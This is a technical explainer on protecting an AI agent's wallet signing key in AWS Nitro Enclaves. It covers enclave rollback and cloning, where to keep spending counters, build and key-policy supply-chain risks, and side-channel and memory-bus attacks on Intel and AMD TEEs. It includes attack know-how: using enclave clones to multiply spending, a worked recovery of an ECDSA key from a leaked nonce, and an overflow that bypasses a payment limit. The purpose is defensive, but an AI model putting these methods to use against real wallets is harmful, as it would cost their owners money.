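Instead of restoring an old counter, the attacker can start several copies of the same enclave, called clones. The clones have the same measurements, so KMS gives each one the signing key. If each clone's counter starts at $0, two clones can together spend $1,000, and ten can spend $5,000.

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes rollback and cloning as two ways of forking an enclave's state. In the spending example, the enclave starts with a total s0, and the first payment i1 updates it to s1 = f(s0, i1). The second payment i2 should then give s2 = f(s1, i2). An attacker who restores an old copy of the state (rollback) or runs a second enclave (cloning) gets f(s0, i2) instead, which leaves the first payment out of the total.

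Research on cloning has concentrated on Intel SGX. SGX sealing keys depend on the processor, so clones that share stored data have to run on the same machine. Nitro clones can run on any server the key policy allows. A condition on PCR4 would restrict them to one parent instance, but the attacker could still start two enclaves on it. Each clone has to get the key from KMS, though, and AWS logs the request. An owner can look for decryptions that don't match a planned restart, but the attacker may already have taken the money by then.

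In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against forking. The other three could detect rollbacks with a monotonic counter, which can only increase, but this did not prevent cloning. Of the five key and password managers in the study, only SGX-KMS was vulnerable, both to rollback and to cloning.

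These results come mainly from design documents, so they may miss faults in working systems. For example, the study lists Phala's SGX-based blockchain (not the dstack platform described earlier) as protected against cloning because it relies on a trusted third party. Yet Wilde and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study, had already described a cloning attack on it. Two enclaves could run the same smart contract at the same address, and the attacker could choose which one answered a customer.

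### Where to keep the counter

The enclave can detect rollbacks with a monotonic counter, which it increments each time it saves its state, storing the new value with the state. After a restart, it rejects any stored state whose value doesn't match the counter. The attacker can't lower the counter to match an old copy.

If the server crashes after the counter goes up but before the new state reaches the disk, the latest saved state no longer matches the counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, a 2017 paper, also notes that such a counter normally belongs to one machine. Moving the enclave to another server therefore requires help from someone both sides trust.

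Hardware counters are also scarce. *CRISP* (2024) reports that the counters in Intel SGX and in TPMs are slow and wear out, and prefers one in a flash-memory chip. According to Briongos and colleagues, cloud customers can't use hardware counters with SGX. Keyfort, a research design for small connected devices, implements counters in software because commercial TEEs rarely offer hardware ones.

A monotonic counter also has to be used correctly to stop clones. Briongos and colleagues describe two enclaves that each add one to a shared counter and then read it. If the attacker pauses the first between these steps until the second has also added one, both read the same value and save different states under it, and both states pass the check. *No Forking Way* (2023) points out that this kind of attack requires both enclaves to run between the same two updates, so running them one after the other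 doesn't work.

An outside database can prevent the problem with conditional updates. Before the signer approves a $40 payment, it sends the database a request to change the day's total from $460 to $500, but only if the total is still $460. The signer releases a signature only after the database confirms the change. If two clones send this request at once, one succeeds and the other must read the new total, which leaves no money for its payment.

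The enclave has to open its own TLS connection to the database and use a credential that the host can't read, so that the attacker can't impersonate the database or write to it himself. Containment Chamber uses an AWS database to store the records that stop an Ethereum validator from signing conflicting messages. Its instructions give the signer's role access to those records, so an intruder on the host who can use that role may be able to change them.

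Owners who don't want to trust a database administrator can spread the counter over several enclaves on different machines, as the research systems ROTE and Narrator do. *No Forking Way* warns that an attacker may be able to clone ROTE's whole group of enclaves while it is starting up, then send some programs to one group and some to the other. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to limit clones directly, using leases that control how many instances of an enclave may run.

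If the whole agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, its counter may be one of many files on a disk. Rollbaccine copies the disk's contents to other machines and restores anything the attacker has rolled back. It requires no changes to the agent's software. In most of Chu and colleagues' tests, it reduced performance by at most 19%, but throughput fell by 71% in a simulated mail server that constantly saved its data.

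Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as an earlier system, Nimble, on write-heavy tasks when Nimble recorded every change separately. But Nimble still handled tens of operations per second in this mode, and an agent that makes a few payments an hour hardly needs more.

Strict rollback protection also makes it harder to repair mistakes. If a faulty update corrupts the agent's records, the owner may want to restore yesterday's backup, which looks just like a rollback attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, Rebound, that allows such a restore only if a policy authorises it. A wallet's spending counter should stay outside the backup, because restoring the files doesn't bring back money the agent has spent.

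A blockchain can also hold the counter. *Giving State to the Stateless*, by Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, studies how a device without lasting memory can use a public ledger to keep track of its state, even if a malicious host relays its messages. An agent's payments are already on the blockchain, so the enclave could add up the day's payments after each restart. But the attacker could hide the latest blocks, so the enclave needs a connection to at least one honest node, as Wilde and colleagues note. The enclave may also have to wait, because Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every 10 minutes, and recent blocks can still change if the chain temporarily splits into two versions.

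If a smart contract holds the money and counts the spending, the enclave doesn't need to keep the current total. The attacker can still restore old state or run ten clones of the enclave, but every payment goes through the same contract, which rejects any that would take the day's total over the limit.

| Where the counter is | Protection against old copies | Protection against clones | Main drawback |
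|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware monotonic counter | Yes | Only if updates can't overlap | Rarely available in the cloud and tied to one machine |
| Outside database with conditional updates | Yes | Yes, if all clones use the same record | The owner has to trust its administrator |
| Blockchain records that the enclave reads | Yes, if it sees the latest blocks | Only if it waits for each payment to appear before signing the next, and clones can't sign at once | Slow, and requires an honest node |
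| Smart contract that holds the money | Yes | Yes | Covers only money in that contract |

For an agent that pays in cryptocurrency, a smart contract is usually the best place for the counter, because nothing on the host can reset it. An agent that signs software or documents has no such contract to check its signatures, so an outside database is a more practical way to enforce rules such as signing only one release a day or never signing two different files under the same version number.

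## Who can change the code that the key trusts?

KMS releases the signing key only to programs with approved measurements, so an intruder on the host can't get the key by running their own program. But someone who helps write, build or approve the program may be able to get it without attacking the enclave, either by adding code to an approved image or by getting their own image approved. KMS then releases the key to that code, and the attestation document looks normal.

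### From source code to key policy

Suppose a developer fixes a fault in the signer that holds the agent's wallet key. The new version has a new PCR0, so it passes through several hands before it can sign anything:

| Step | What happens | Who could subvert it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Developers change the code, and colleagues review it | A dishonest developer, or the supplier of a software package the signer uses |
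| Build | A server downloads the packages and compiles the program | Anyone who controls the build server or the compiler |
| Image | A tool joins the program with a kernel and start-up files | Anyone who can replace one of these parts |
| Measurement | The tool computes the PCR values, and someone passes them on | Anyone who can swap the values on the way |
| Approval | Colleagues confirm that the values belong to the reviewed source | Approvers who are dishonest or don't check |
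| Key policy | An administrator enters the new values in KMS | Any administrator who can edit the policy |

In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, attackers got into the company's build system and added malicious code to signed updates, which went to thousands of customers (AWS, 2024). If someone added malicious code to the signer's build in the same way, the hypervisor would measure the malicious image correctly, and KMS would release the key once an administrator copied the new PCR0 into the policy.

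Fireblocks builds its enclave images inside another enclave. As AWS and Fireblocks describe the process, staff create this builder once, on a machine without a network connection. For each release, the build server starts the builder, which downloads the source and checks that several maintainers have signed that exact version. The builder then sends its attestation document to a secrets store, receives the key for signing images, and builds the release. An intruder on the build server can block a release but can't alter it or copy the image-signing key. To get malicious code into the image, the intruder would have to corrupt enough maintainers or hide the code where they don't look, for example in a package.

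### Rebuilding the image

Reviewers read source code, but PCR0 covers compiled files. A reproducible build lets reviewers check that the compiled files match the source, because anyone who compiles the same source gets the same measurements. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* distinguishes reproducible builds from deterministic ones, which always produce the same output from the same inputs. For a build to be reproducible, outsiders must also be able to recreate the inputs, so the developer has to fix the exact version of each one.

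Ordinary builds can differ for trivial reasons. Winter, Giles and colleagues (2022), in *Nitriding*, a toolkit for Nitro Enclaves, point out that Docker records timestamps, so two builds of identical code have different PCR0 values. They use another tool, kaniko, to avoid this. Someone who wants to verify the signer needs:

- The signer's source code and the exact versions of all its packages
- The same compiler and the same base image (a ready-made set of Linux files), identified by its hash, because a label such as "latest" may refer to different files next week
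- The same version of the tool that assembles the enclave image
- The same kernel, boot command line and start-up files
- The same target processor, because AWS's example has one PCR0 for Intel and AMD servers and another for Graviton

The British bank Monzo fixed its versions in this way and got consistent measurements, but still found the method fragile. Monzo's *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* explains that any command in a Docker build can download files from the internet, so a later build might differ without warning. Engineers also couldn't easily tell whether an image contained a version of the XZ compression library in which an attacker had hidden a back door. Monzo switched to Nix, a build tool that blocks network access except for downloads whose hashes are known in advance. A second engineer can now rebuild an image and confirm that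 the first didn't alter it.

But Monzo was still taking the kernel and the start-up program, init, from AWS as precompiled binaries. Trail of Bits compared three copies of such files for version 1.2.2 of AWS's tool: those installed on an EC2 instance, those in AWS's public repository, and those it built from AWS's source. The first two kernels were identical, and the one Trail of Bits built differed, probably because of its configuration. For init and the driver that communicates with the hypervisor, all three copies had different hashes. Both files run inside the enclave, where malicious code could reach the signing key, though the different hashes don't prove tampering. An owner has to investigate the differences or trust AWS's files.

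Trail of Bits also found that no PCR covers an image's metadata section, which records build details such as the Docker version. Anyone can rewrite this section without changing the measurements, so a verifier shouldn't rely on it. Monzo found that AWS's tool adds a timestamp to each image file. This changes the file's hash even when the program and its PCRs stay the same, so the hash can't replace the PCRs.

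A compromised compiler can produce the same compromised image for everyone who uses it. Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described how a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source. According to AWS, Turnkey reduces this risk by building its compilers from source too, starting from a program of only 181 bytes, which is short enough for a person to inspect.

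*Attestable builds* (2025) argues that reproducible builds offer effective security only when independent builders keep comparing their results with the distributed files. The paper proposes compiling the program inside a TEE, which would attest that the build ran correctly. Customers could then check the attestation instead of rebuilding the program, but they would have to trust that TEE and the build software.

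### Bugs in approved code

Suppose the new signer should reject any payment above 1 ETH. Ethereum stores amounts as 256-bit numbers in wei, and 1 ETH is 10^18 wei. If the signer copies the amount into a 64-bit variable before checking the limit, the variable holds only the remainder after division by 2^64. A payment of 2^64 + 1 wei, about 18.4 ETH, then passes the check as 1 wei, and the signer signs the transaction for the full amount.

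Every check described above would still succeed. Customers could rebuild the image and get the right PCR0, and KMS would release the key, because the measurement identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is safe. Similarly, enclaves containing AWS's C toolkit had valid attestation documents both before and after Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in the toolkit.

Publishing the source lets outsiders look for such bugs, though attackers can look too. Once someone finds one, the owner has to get a corrected version approved quickly. If the bug could have exposed the signing key, the owner also has to move the money to a new wallet.

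### Approving an image or a certificate

A key policy that lists PCR0 must be edited every time the image is updated, while one based on PCR8 allows any image signed under the same certificate. AWS recommends combining PCR8 with PCR3 for flexibility.

If the KMS policy relies on PCR8 alone, a thief who has the certificate's private key can also get the agent's wallet key. He can write a program that prints the wallet key, sign its image with the certificate's key and get KMS to release the wallet key to it. If the policy also checks PCR3, he has to run the program on a server with the owner's IAM role. This stops an outsider who has stolen only the certificate's key, but not one who has also broken into the parent instance, which already has that role.

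AWS tells developers to create the certificate's key with OpenSSL and pass the file to `nitro-cli`, the tool that builds the image. Trail of Bits criticises this procedure because it places the key on an EC2 instance. If that instance is also the signer's parent, an intruder there can both sign a modified image and run it. Trail of Bits prefers signing images on an offline machine or, failing that, with a key in an HSM or KMS.

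AWS's tool now accepts a KMS key for approving programs. A thief can't copy such a key, but anyone with permission to call Sign on it can approve a program. As with wallet keys, KMS can't restrict Sign to an attested enclave.

Certificates also expire, and an enclave with an expired certificate won't start. AWS's sample command creates a certificate valid for 20 days, so a signer that restarted on day 21 would stay offline until someone signed its image again. AWS and Fireblocks write that all images signed with the same key have the same PCR8. But PCR8 is a hash of the whole certificate in Trail of Bits' formula, so renewing the certificate would change PCR8 even if the key stayed the same, and the policy would need an update.

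PCR0 is the safer choice for a wallet signer, which should rarely change. PCR8 suits programs that change often and guard less valuable secrets.

### Administrators who can edit the policy

Anyone who can edit the policy can authorize another program, whichever register the policy uses. An administrator could add the PCR0 of a program that prints the wallet key. They could also delete the attestation condition, decrypt the data key on their own laptop and use it to recover the wallet key from its stored copy. The owner must also trust anyone who can assign themselves a role that can edit the policy, like the one the Resolv attackers found.

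The owner can't bar everyone from changing the code that the key trusts, because someone has to approve the next version. But the owner can keep the KMS key in a separate AWS account that the signer's developers can't administer, and require two people for each change. Monzo built a system that requires more than one person for sensitive actions in AWS, and runs it in Nitro Enclaves.

Owners can also look for suspicious changes. *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who's Checking the Enclave?* (Ruiz and Vílchez López) describes two automated checks that Prowler now offers. One compares the PCR values in the key policy with a list of approved values from the build system, which may reveal a rogue entry before anyone uses it. The other searches AWS's request log for attestations from unknown images. This second check can only find programs that have already contacted KMS, and by then the attacker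 may have emptied the wallet. It would also miss an administrator who deleted the condition and sent an ordinary request without an attestation document.

### Requiring several people to release the key

Turnkey relies on several operators, rather than a KMS policy, to release its secrets. Its enclaves encrypt wallet seeds with a key derived from a master secret, the Quorum Key. Each operator holds a share of the Quorum Key, and it takes a set number of shares to reconstruct it.

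Shamir's secret sharing is a common way to split a secret. To let any two of three operators recover a secret number Q, a program picks a random number a and computes f(t) = Q + a·t, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The three operators each get one share, f(1), f(2) or f(3). The first two can compute Q as 2·f(1) − f(2), and any other pair can use a similar formula. An operator with only one share learns nothing about Q, because for every possible Q there is a value of a that fits.

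AWS describes how Turnkey uses its shares when it deploys a new release:

1. The enclave starts without the Quorum Key and waits.
2. Each operator independently builds the software from source and compares the resulting PCR values with those in the enclave's attestation document.
3. If the values match, the operator sends his share to the enclave.
4. Once enough shares have arrived, the enclave reconstructs the Quorum Key and launches the application.

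If one engineer deployed an altered build, the other operators would see the wrong PCR values and withhold their shares. Mostov, who works at Turnkey, writes in *Trusted Execution Environments are secure* that the Quorum Key can also pass from one enclave to another during an upgrade, after they check each other's attestation. A quorum still has to approve the new code. Mostov says the attestation also covers environment variables, firewall rules and the list of people who approved the code. He cites an audit of the AI service Venice, which found that someone could enable administrator access without the attestation showing it.

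Mostov's claim that operators provably cannot access users' encrypted data holds only as long as too few of them collude. Enough operators could presumably combine their shares on an ordinary computer, reconstruct the Quorum Key and, with a copy of the database, decrypt the wallet seeds without an enclave. Turnkey's threat model, as AWS presents it, counts the groups that hold the shares among the trusted parties. The operators also have to check the PCR values themselves, because if five people accept the values from one colleague's message, that colleague can choose the program alone.

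Trail of Bits (2025) says it helped Turnkey improve how its enclaves verify one another, though the case study also advertises Trail of Bits' consulting.

### Trusting AWS

A quorum of operators still relies on measurements from AWS's hypervisor. Someone who could alter the hypervisor could make it report an approved PCR0 for any program, or could read the signing key from the enclave's memory.

AWS says its employees can't access customers' data. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* says nobody can log in to the underlying servers or read the memory of customers' instances. Staff can carry out maintenance only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can access customer data. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* says several people review and approve every change to Nitro's own code before AWS introduces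 it in stages. Wilson's (2026) *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* notes that AWS has also written its restrictions on operator access into its service terms. Those terms give customers a legal claim but can't reverse a blockchain payment.

In late 2022, AWS commissioned the security consultancy NCC Group to review this design. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the report, assesses seven statements by AWS, including those about logging in and customer data. Redford and Kuan examined the administrative commands, the staff allowed to use them, and the process for developing and deploying Nitro's software. They found no gaps in the design and concluded that it supported all seven statements.

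NCC Group's reviewers relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's design documents. They did no practical tests and did not examine the implementation in detail. The review excluded the hypervisor's code, the firmware, Nitro's special hardware cards and physical security. The reviewers could not guarantee that AWS's information was accurate or that the real system matched the design. None of the seven statements concerns the measurement of enclaves or the key that signs attestation documents. Liguori quotes the finding of no gaps without mentioning that NCC Group did no testing.

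There appears to be no newer public review by an outside company. NCC Group's report is still the only one in Wilson's 2026 list of evidence for AWS's claims. The other items are two AWS white papers and the service terms.

AWS has since produced stronger evidence for part of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS formally verified this component, proving mathematically that a model of the software behaves as specified in every possible state. The proofs, about 330,000 lines according to Wilson, cover the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines, among other properties. Mulligan, Mure and colleagues, who worked on the verification, describe it in a conference talk.

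These proofs go deeper than NCC Group's review, but they cover only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They also assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The component runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, so an agent's enclave on an Intel or AMD server doesn't benefit. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

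An owner who doesn't want to depend on AWS alone can keep the money in a smart contract that requires two signatures, one from the Nitro Enclave and one from a key held by another provider. A dishonest AWS insider who obtained the enclave's key still couldn't move the money without the second signature.

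## Can side channels or physical attacks extract the key?

Even if the signer's code and the hypervisor are sound, outsiders may be able to observe some of what the physical processor does. A side channel is a leak of secrets through timing, memory traffic or another by-product of computation. Researchers have used side channels to recover keys from the latest Intel and AMD TEEs, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Most of these attacks require physical access to the server. No one appears to have published such an attack against a Nitro Enclave, but hardly anyone outside AWS has had the chance to try.

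### Why a small leak is enough

Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets commonly sign with ECDSA. With d for the signing key (x in the earlier examples), the signature equation is

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n,

where z is the message's hash, r comes from the secret number k, and k⁻¹ is the inverse of k modulo the prime n. Only d and k are secret, so k alone reveals the signing key:

d = (s·k − z)·r⁻¹ mod n.

A toy example uses n = 101, d = 37, k = 12, r = 45 and z = 58. Here r is arbitrary, but a real signer computes it from k on an elliptic curve.

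1. The signer computes z + r·d = 58 + 45·37 = 1,723, which leaves a remainder of 6.
2. The inverse of 12 is 59, because 12·59 = 708 = 7·101 + 1. So s = 59·6 = 354, which leaves 51.
3. An attacker who has learned that k = 12 computes s·k = 51·12 = 612, which leaves 6. He subtracts z and gets −52, which equals 49 modulo 101.
4. The inverse of 45 is 9, because 45·9 = 405 = 4·101 + 1. So d = 49·9 = 441, which leaves 37.

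A single signature was enough to recover the key. In a real wallet n has 256 bits, but the same calculation takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Cryptographers call k a nonce. Unlike the nonces in attestation documents, it must stay secret, and the signer must never use it twice. If the signer above used k = 12 again for a message with z = 70, the new signature would have s = 52. The two z values would differ by 12 and the two s values by 1, so anyone could recover k from the two public transactions by dividing 12 by 1.

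An attacker can also recover the key from partial knowledge of k. Each signature satisfies k = s⁻¹·z + s⁻¹·r·d mod n. If the attacker knows that the first eight of k's 256 bits are zeros, the signature rules out all but about one in 256 wrong guesses for d, because the rest would make k too large. In principle, 32 such signatures are enough to single out the key. Trying every d is impossible, but a method called lattice reduction can find the key from somewhat more than 32 signatures.

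An attacker might learn about those leading zeros by timing the program, because a simple program skips them and finishes slightly sooner. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack on Trusted Platform Modules that combined timing measurements with lattice methods and required no physical access.

Many libraries derive k from the signing key and the message, which prevents accidental reuse and avoids the need for good random numbers. But the program can still leak k while computing with it. Schnorr signatures have the same weakness, since anyone who learns the random number r in s = r + e·x can compute the signing key x.

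### What constant-time code can't hide

Developers of cryptographic software try to write constant-time code, in which neither the running time nor the memory addresses depend on a secret. Such code doesn't skip the leading zeros of a secret number. To look up a table entry whose position is secret, it reads every entry and keeps only the one it needs.

Constant-time code defeats many attacks, including some physical ones. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access can watch which memory addresses an enclave uses, because the processor doesn't encrypt the addresses it sends to memory. A signer with constant-time code would show the same sequence of addresses whatever its key.

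Constant-time code relies on the processor's memory encryption to hide the data at those addresses, and on current server TEEs that encryption is deterministic. Sakurai explains that the same data at the same physical address gives the same ciphertext as long as the encryption key is unchanged. Suppose a memory location holds either "yes" or "no". An observer who sees ciphertexts A, B, B, A there can't decrypt them, but he knows that the first and last values were the same. If he can also work out when the program must have stored "yes", he knows which ciphertext stands for it.

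A signer works through k in small pieces, and each piece affects the values it stores next. Repeated ciphertexts can therefore reveal parts of k even if the program takes the same time and uses the same addresses for every signature. Developers can mix fresh random numbers into these values so that ciphertexts don't repeat, but they have to do this everywhere the program handles k.

On older AMD processors, a malicious hypervisor could read the ciphertexts without any extra hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several attacks that did so, and others that extracted secrets through performance counters and power readings. AMD responded with Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, and with a way to shield the performance counters. Neither measure protects against someone who reads the ciphertext from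 the wires between the processor and the memory.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on the memory bus, the wires that connect the processor to memory. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively monitors encrypted traffic. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. Both attacks targeted servers with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven describes Battering RAM as a successor to its team's 2024 BadRAM attack. Intel and AMD had addressed BadRAM with software fixes, but the new interposer bypasses them.

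*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) followed in late October and describes an attack that works on DDR5, the newer type of memory. The attacker must place an interposer in the server and control its operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and say a hobbyist could do the same.

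The researchers tested SGX and TDX on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Listens to encrypted traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Listens to encrypted traffic |
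| TEEs affected | SGX | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Up to about $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker can gain | SGX attestation keys | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory, including attestation keys | SGX and TDX attestation keys, and applications' own keys |

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives a cost range for the two DDR4 attacks. The cost for WireTap is the upper end of that range.

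TEE.fail extends WireTap's approach to DDR5 memory. Battering RAM doesn't appear to have a DDR5 version yet. Intel says an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, but it doesn't offer this mode as a remedy for passive listening.

The most valuable key that Chuang and colleagues recovered was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX attestations. Each machine has one, guarded by an enclave that Intel supplies. They needed one signing operation to extract it. CyberInsider reports that they recovered ECDSA nonces and computed the key from those, as in the toy calculation above but with full-size numbers.

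The machines had the attestation status UpToDate, Intel's highest rating, so a customer who checked for missing security updates would have found none. Chuang and colleagues believe theirs is the first attack to extract an attestation key from a TDX system with this rating.

On the AMD system, they recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine even though the processor had Ciphertext Hiding and the machine used constant-time ECDSA code from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. This may be the more worrying result for an agent's wallet, because the developer had done nothing wrong.

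### One stolen key, or any number of forged attestations

An attacker can attach a memory tap to the server that holds an agent's signing key and steal that key. The attacker can also tap their own server, steal its attestation key, and use it to sign false attestations about other machines.

The first attack normally harms one agent, and the attacker has to reach the right server. It can harm more agents if several machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, a confidential smart-contract blockchain whose tokens were worth $57 million in total. Every validator's enclave holds the same master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing a forged attestation.

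For the second attack, the attacker doesn't have to go near the agent's server. With the key from his own machine, he can sign a report claiming that an ordinary computer is an enclave with any measurements he likes. Suppose the investment fund's agent runs in a TDX virtual machine. The attacker could send customers a report containing the published program's measurements and his own public key. Even customers who checked the report correctly would accept it and send him their deposits.

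Forged attestations can also lead to key theft. A service such as dstack-KMS sends an agent's signing key to any machine whose report shows approved measurements, so an attacker with a forged report could presumably obtain the key over the network. Chuang and colleagues say they could break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

In two other demonstrations, they faked where a program was running. In the first, they ran AI workloads with no TEE protection but passed the attestation check for Nvidia's graphics processors by using an attestation from a different computer. In the second, they attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble Ethereum blocks and handles millions of dollars each month. A dishonest operator could read its secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being noticed.

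The remedies also differ. The owner of a stolen wallet key can move the money if he finds out in time. A stolen attestation key remains usable until the chip maker revokes the machine's certificate or verifiers stop accepting that machine. Either way, someone must first discover which machine was compromised, and an attacker who broke into his own server at home has no reason to report it.

### A forgery that needs no physical access

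On one generation of AMD processors, attackers can forge attestations without physical access to the server. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software attack on the EPYC Milan, the first AMD processor to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host and the ability to replace the motherboard firmware, which many servers allow through their remote management controller.

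AMD had designed SEV-SNP so that a fault in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and its security processor derives a separate seed for each firmware version by repeated hashing:

seed(i − 1) = H(seed(i)), starting from the root at version 255.

Firmware version 5 receives seed(5), from which it can compute seed(4) and seed(3). It can't compute seed(6), because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash function H. The attestation key depends on the seed, so an attacker who takes over version 5 shouldn't be able to pose as version 6.

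Shen and Qin obtained the root seed. With it, they could compute the seed for every firmware version and sign attestation reports for any of them, including versions AMD hasn't released. Accepting only the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect a customer.

Part of the attack relies on a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The flaw is in code built into the silicon, which AMD can't remove from existing chips. AMD's earlier defence was to raise the version number, which works only while the root seed stays secret. The flaw doesn't affect newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, which check firmware more thoroughly.

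AMD replied in April that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the older flaw. Shen and Qin confirmed this dependency, but it doesn't make the forged reports any easier to recognise. A verifier who wants protection from whoever runs the host should reject reports from Milan processors.

Other recent attacks on SEV-SNP have been easier to fix. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and StackWarp, from 2025 and 2026, let a malicious hypervisor undermine a confidential virtual machine through faults in how the processor starts up or runs. AMD issued updates and raised the version numbers that appear in attestation reports. A verifier needs to set a minimum version to reject unpatched machines, because their reports are still validly signed.

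### The chip makers' replies

Neither AMD nor Intel treats the memory-bus attacks as faults it has to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that the attack compromised encrypted data but says it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on all three attacks. It says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed memory, and notes that it said so in 2021. It didn't plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for WireTap or Battering RAM.

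*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, defends excluding physical attacks from the threat model. It argues that the design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the silicon, and that the recent attacks confirm this exclusion was right. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), by contrast, argues that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access, since their purpose is to separate control of the chip from control of the data.

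Which of these is more convincing depends on the customer. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may fear an intruder with administrator rights much more than a technician with physical access, in which case TEE.fail changes little for it. But many blockchain projects let anyone join with any machine that passes attestation, and use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operators. Chuang and colleagues call this a clear gap between how TEEs were designed and how they are used. The same problem arises when an agent's developer claims to have no access to its key but owns the server it runs on.

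A real fix would require new hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. The older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and the server version had to support a terabyte. Sakurai adds that Intel dropped the older design partly because it was slow, and considers waiting for a hardware solution unrealistic as of 2026.

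### Checking who holds the machine

If a TEE can't resist someone with physical access, customers can ask who has that access, but ordinary attestation doesn't show this. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that security at AWS, Microsoft and Google data centres makes such attacks harder, but that users can't tell where a server is.

Several organisations are working on this, and most of their methods rely on an identifier unique to each processor. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, a data centre's operator signs a certificate for each chip it owns. The customer verifies the attestation as usual, then checks that the chip's identifier matches one of these certificates. On a TDX server, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

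This also works against forged attestations. When an attacker steals an attestation key from his own server, Intel's certificate still ties that key to his chip. He can lie about the program, the measurements and the firmware, but a verifier can still detect the forgery because no trusted company has vouched for his chip's identifier.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
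| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud providers registered with it | Covers only SEV-SNP and apparently isn't open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations with a shared registry | Registration is laborious, and additions need a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | So far a prototype |

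The comparison is largely the work of Sakurai, who works for Acompany, which developed TEE Anchor. Intel's version is still being standardised. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft published in July, describes how a verifier can learn the owner's identity without trusting the platform's own claims.

All of these methods require users to trust an operator again, which many TEE users had hoped to avoid, and they don't protect against that operator's own staff. They can also fail if someone extracts a machine's keys before it reaches the data centre, for example while a dealer has it. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant data when the machine goes into service. When the operator sells an old server, it has to revoke that server's certificate, or the buyer could attack a machine that customers still trust.

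Chuang and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a key service gives secrets only to specific processors on a list. This would suit an agent that runs on two or three known servers. The list needs editing whenever a server fails, as does a key policy with PCR4.

### What this means for a Nitro Enclave

A key stolen from an Intel or AMD processor does not help an attacker forge a Nitro attestation document, because AWS signs those documents under its own certificates. None of the three memory-bus attacks targeted AWS's signing keys. If one of those keys leaked, an attacker could forge documents with any PCR values, and with stolen credentials for the right role he could request an agent's data key from KMS. AWS runs KMS, so it might be able to block these requests quickly. Outside verifiers would be slower to react. AWS tells them not to check whether certificates have been revoked,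 so they might accept forgeries until the certificates expired.

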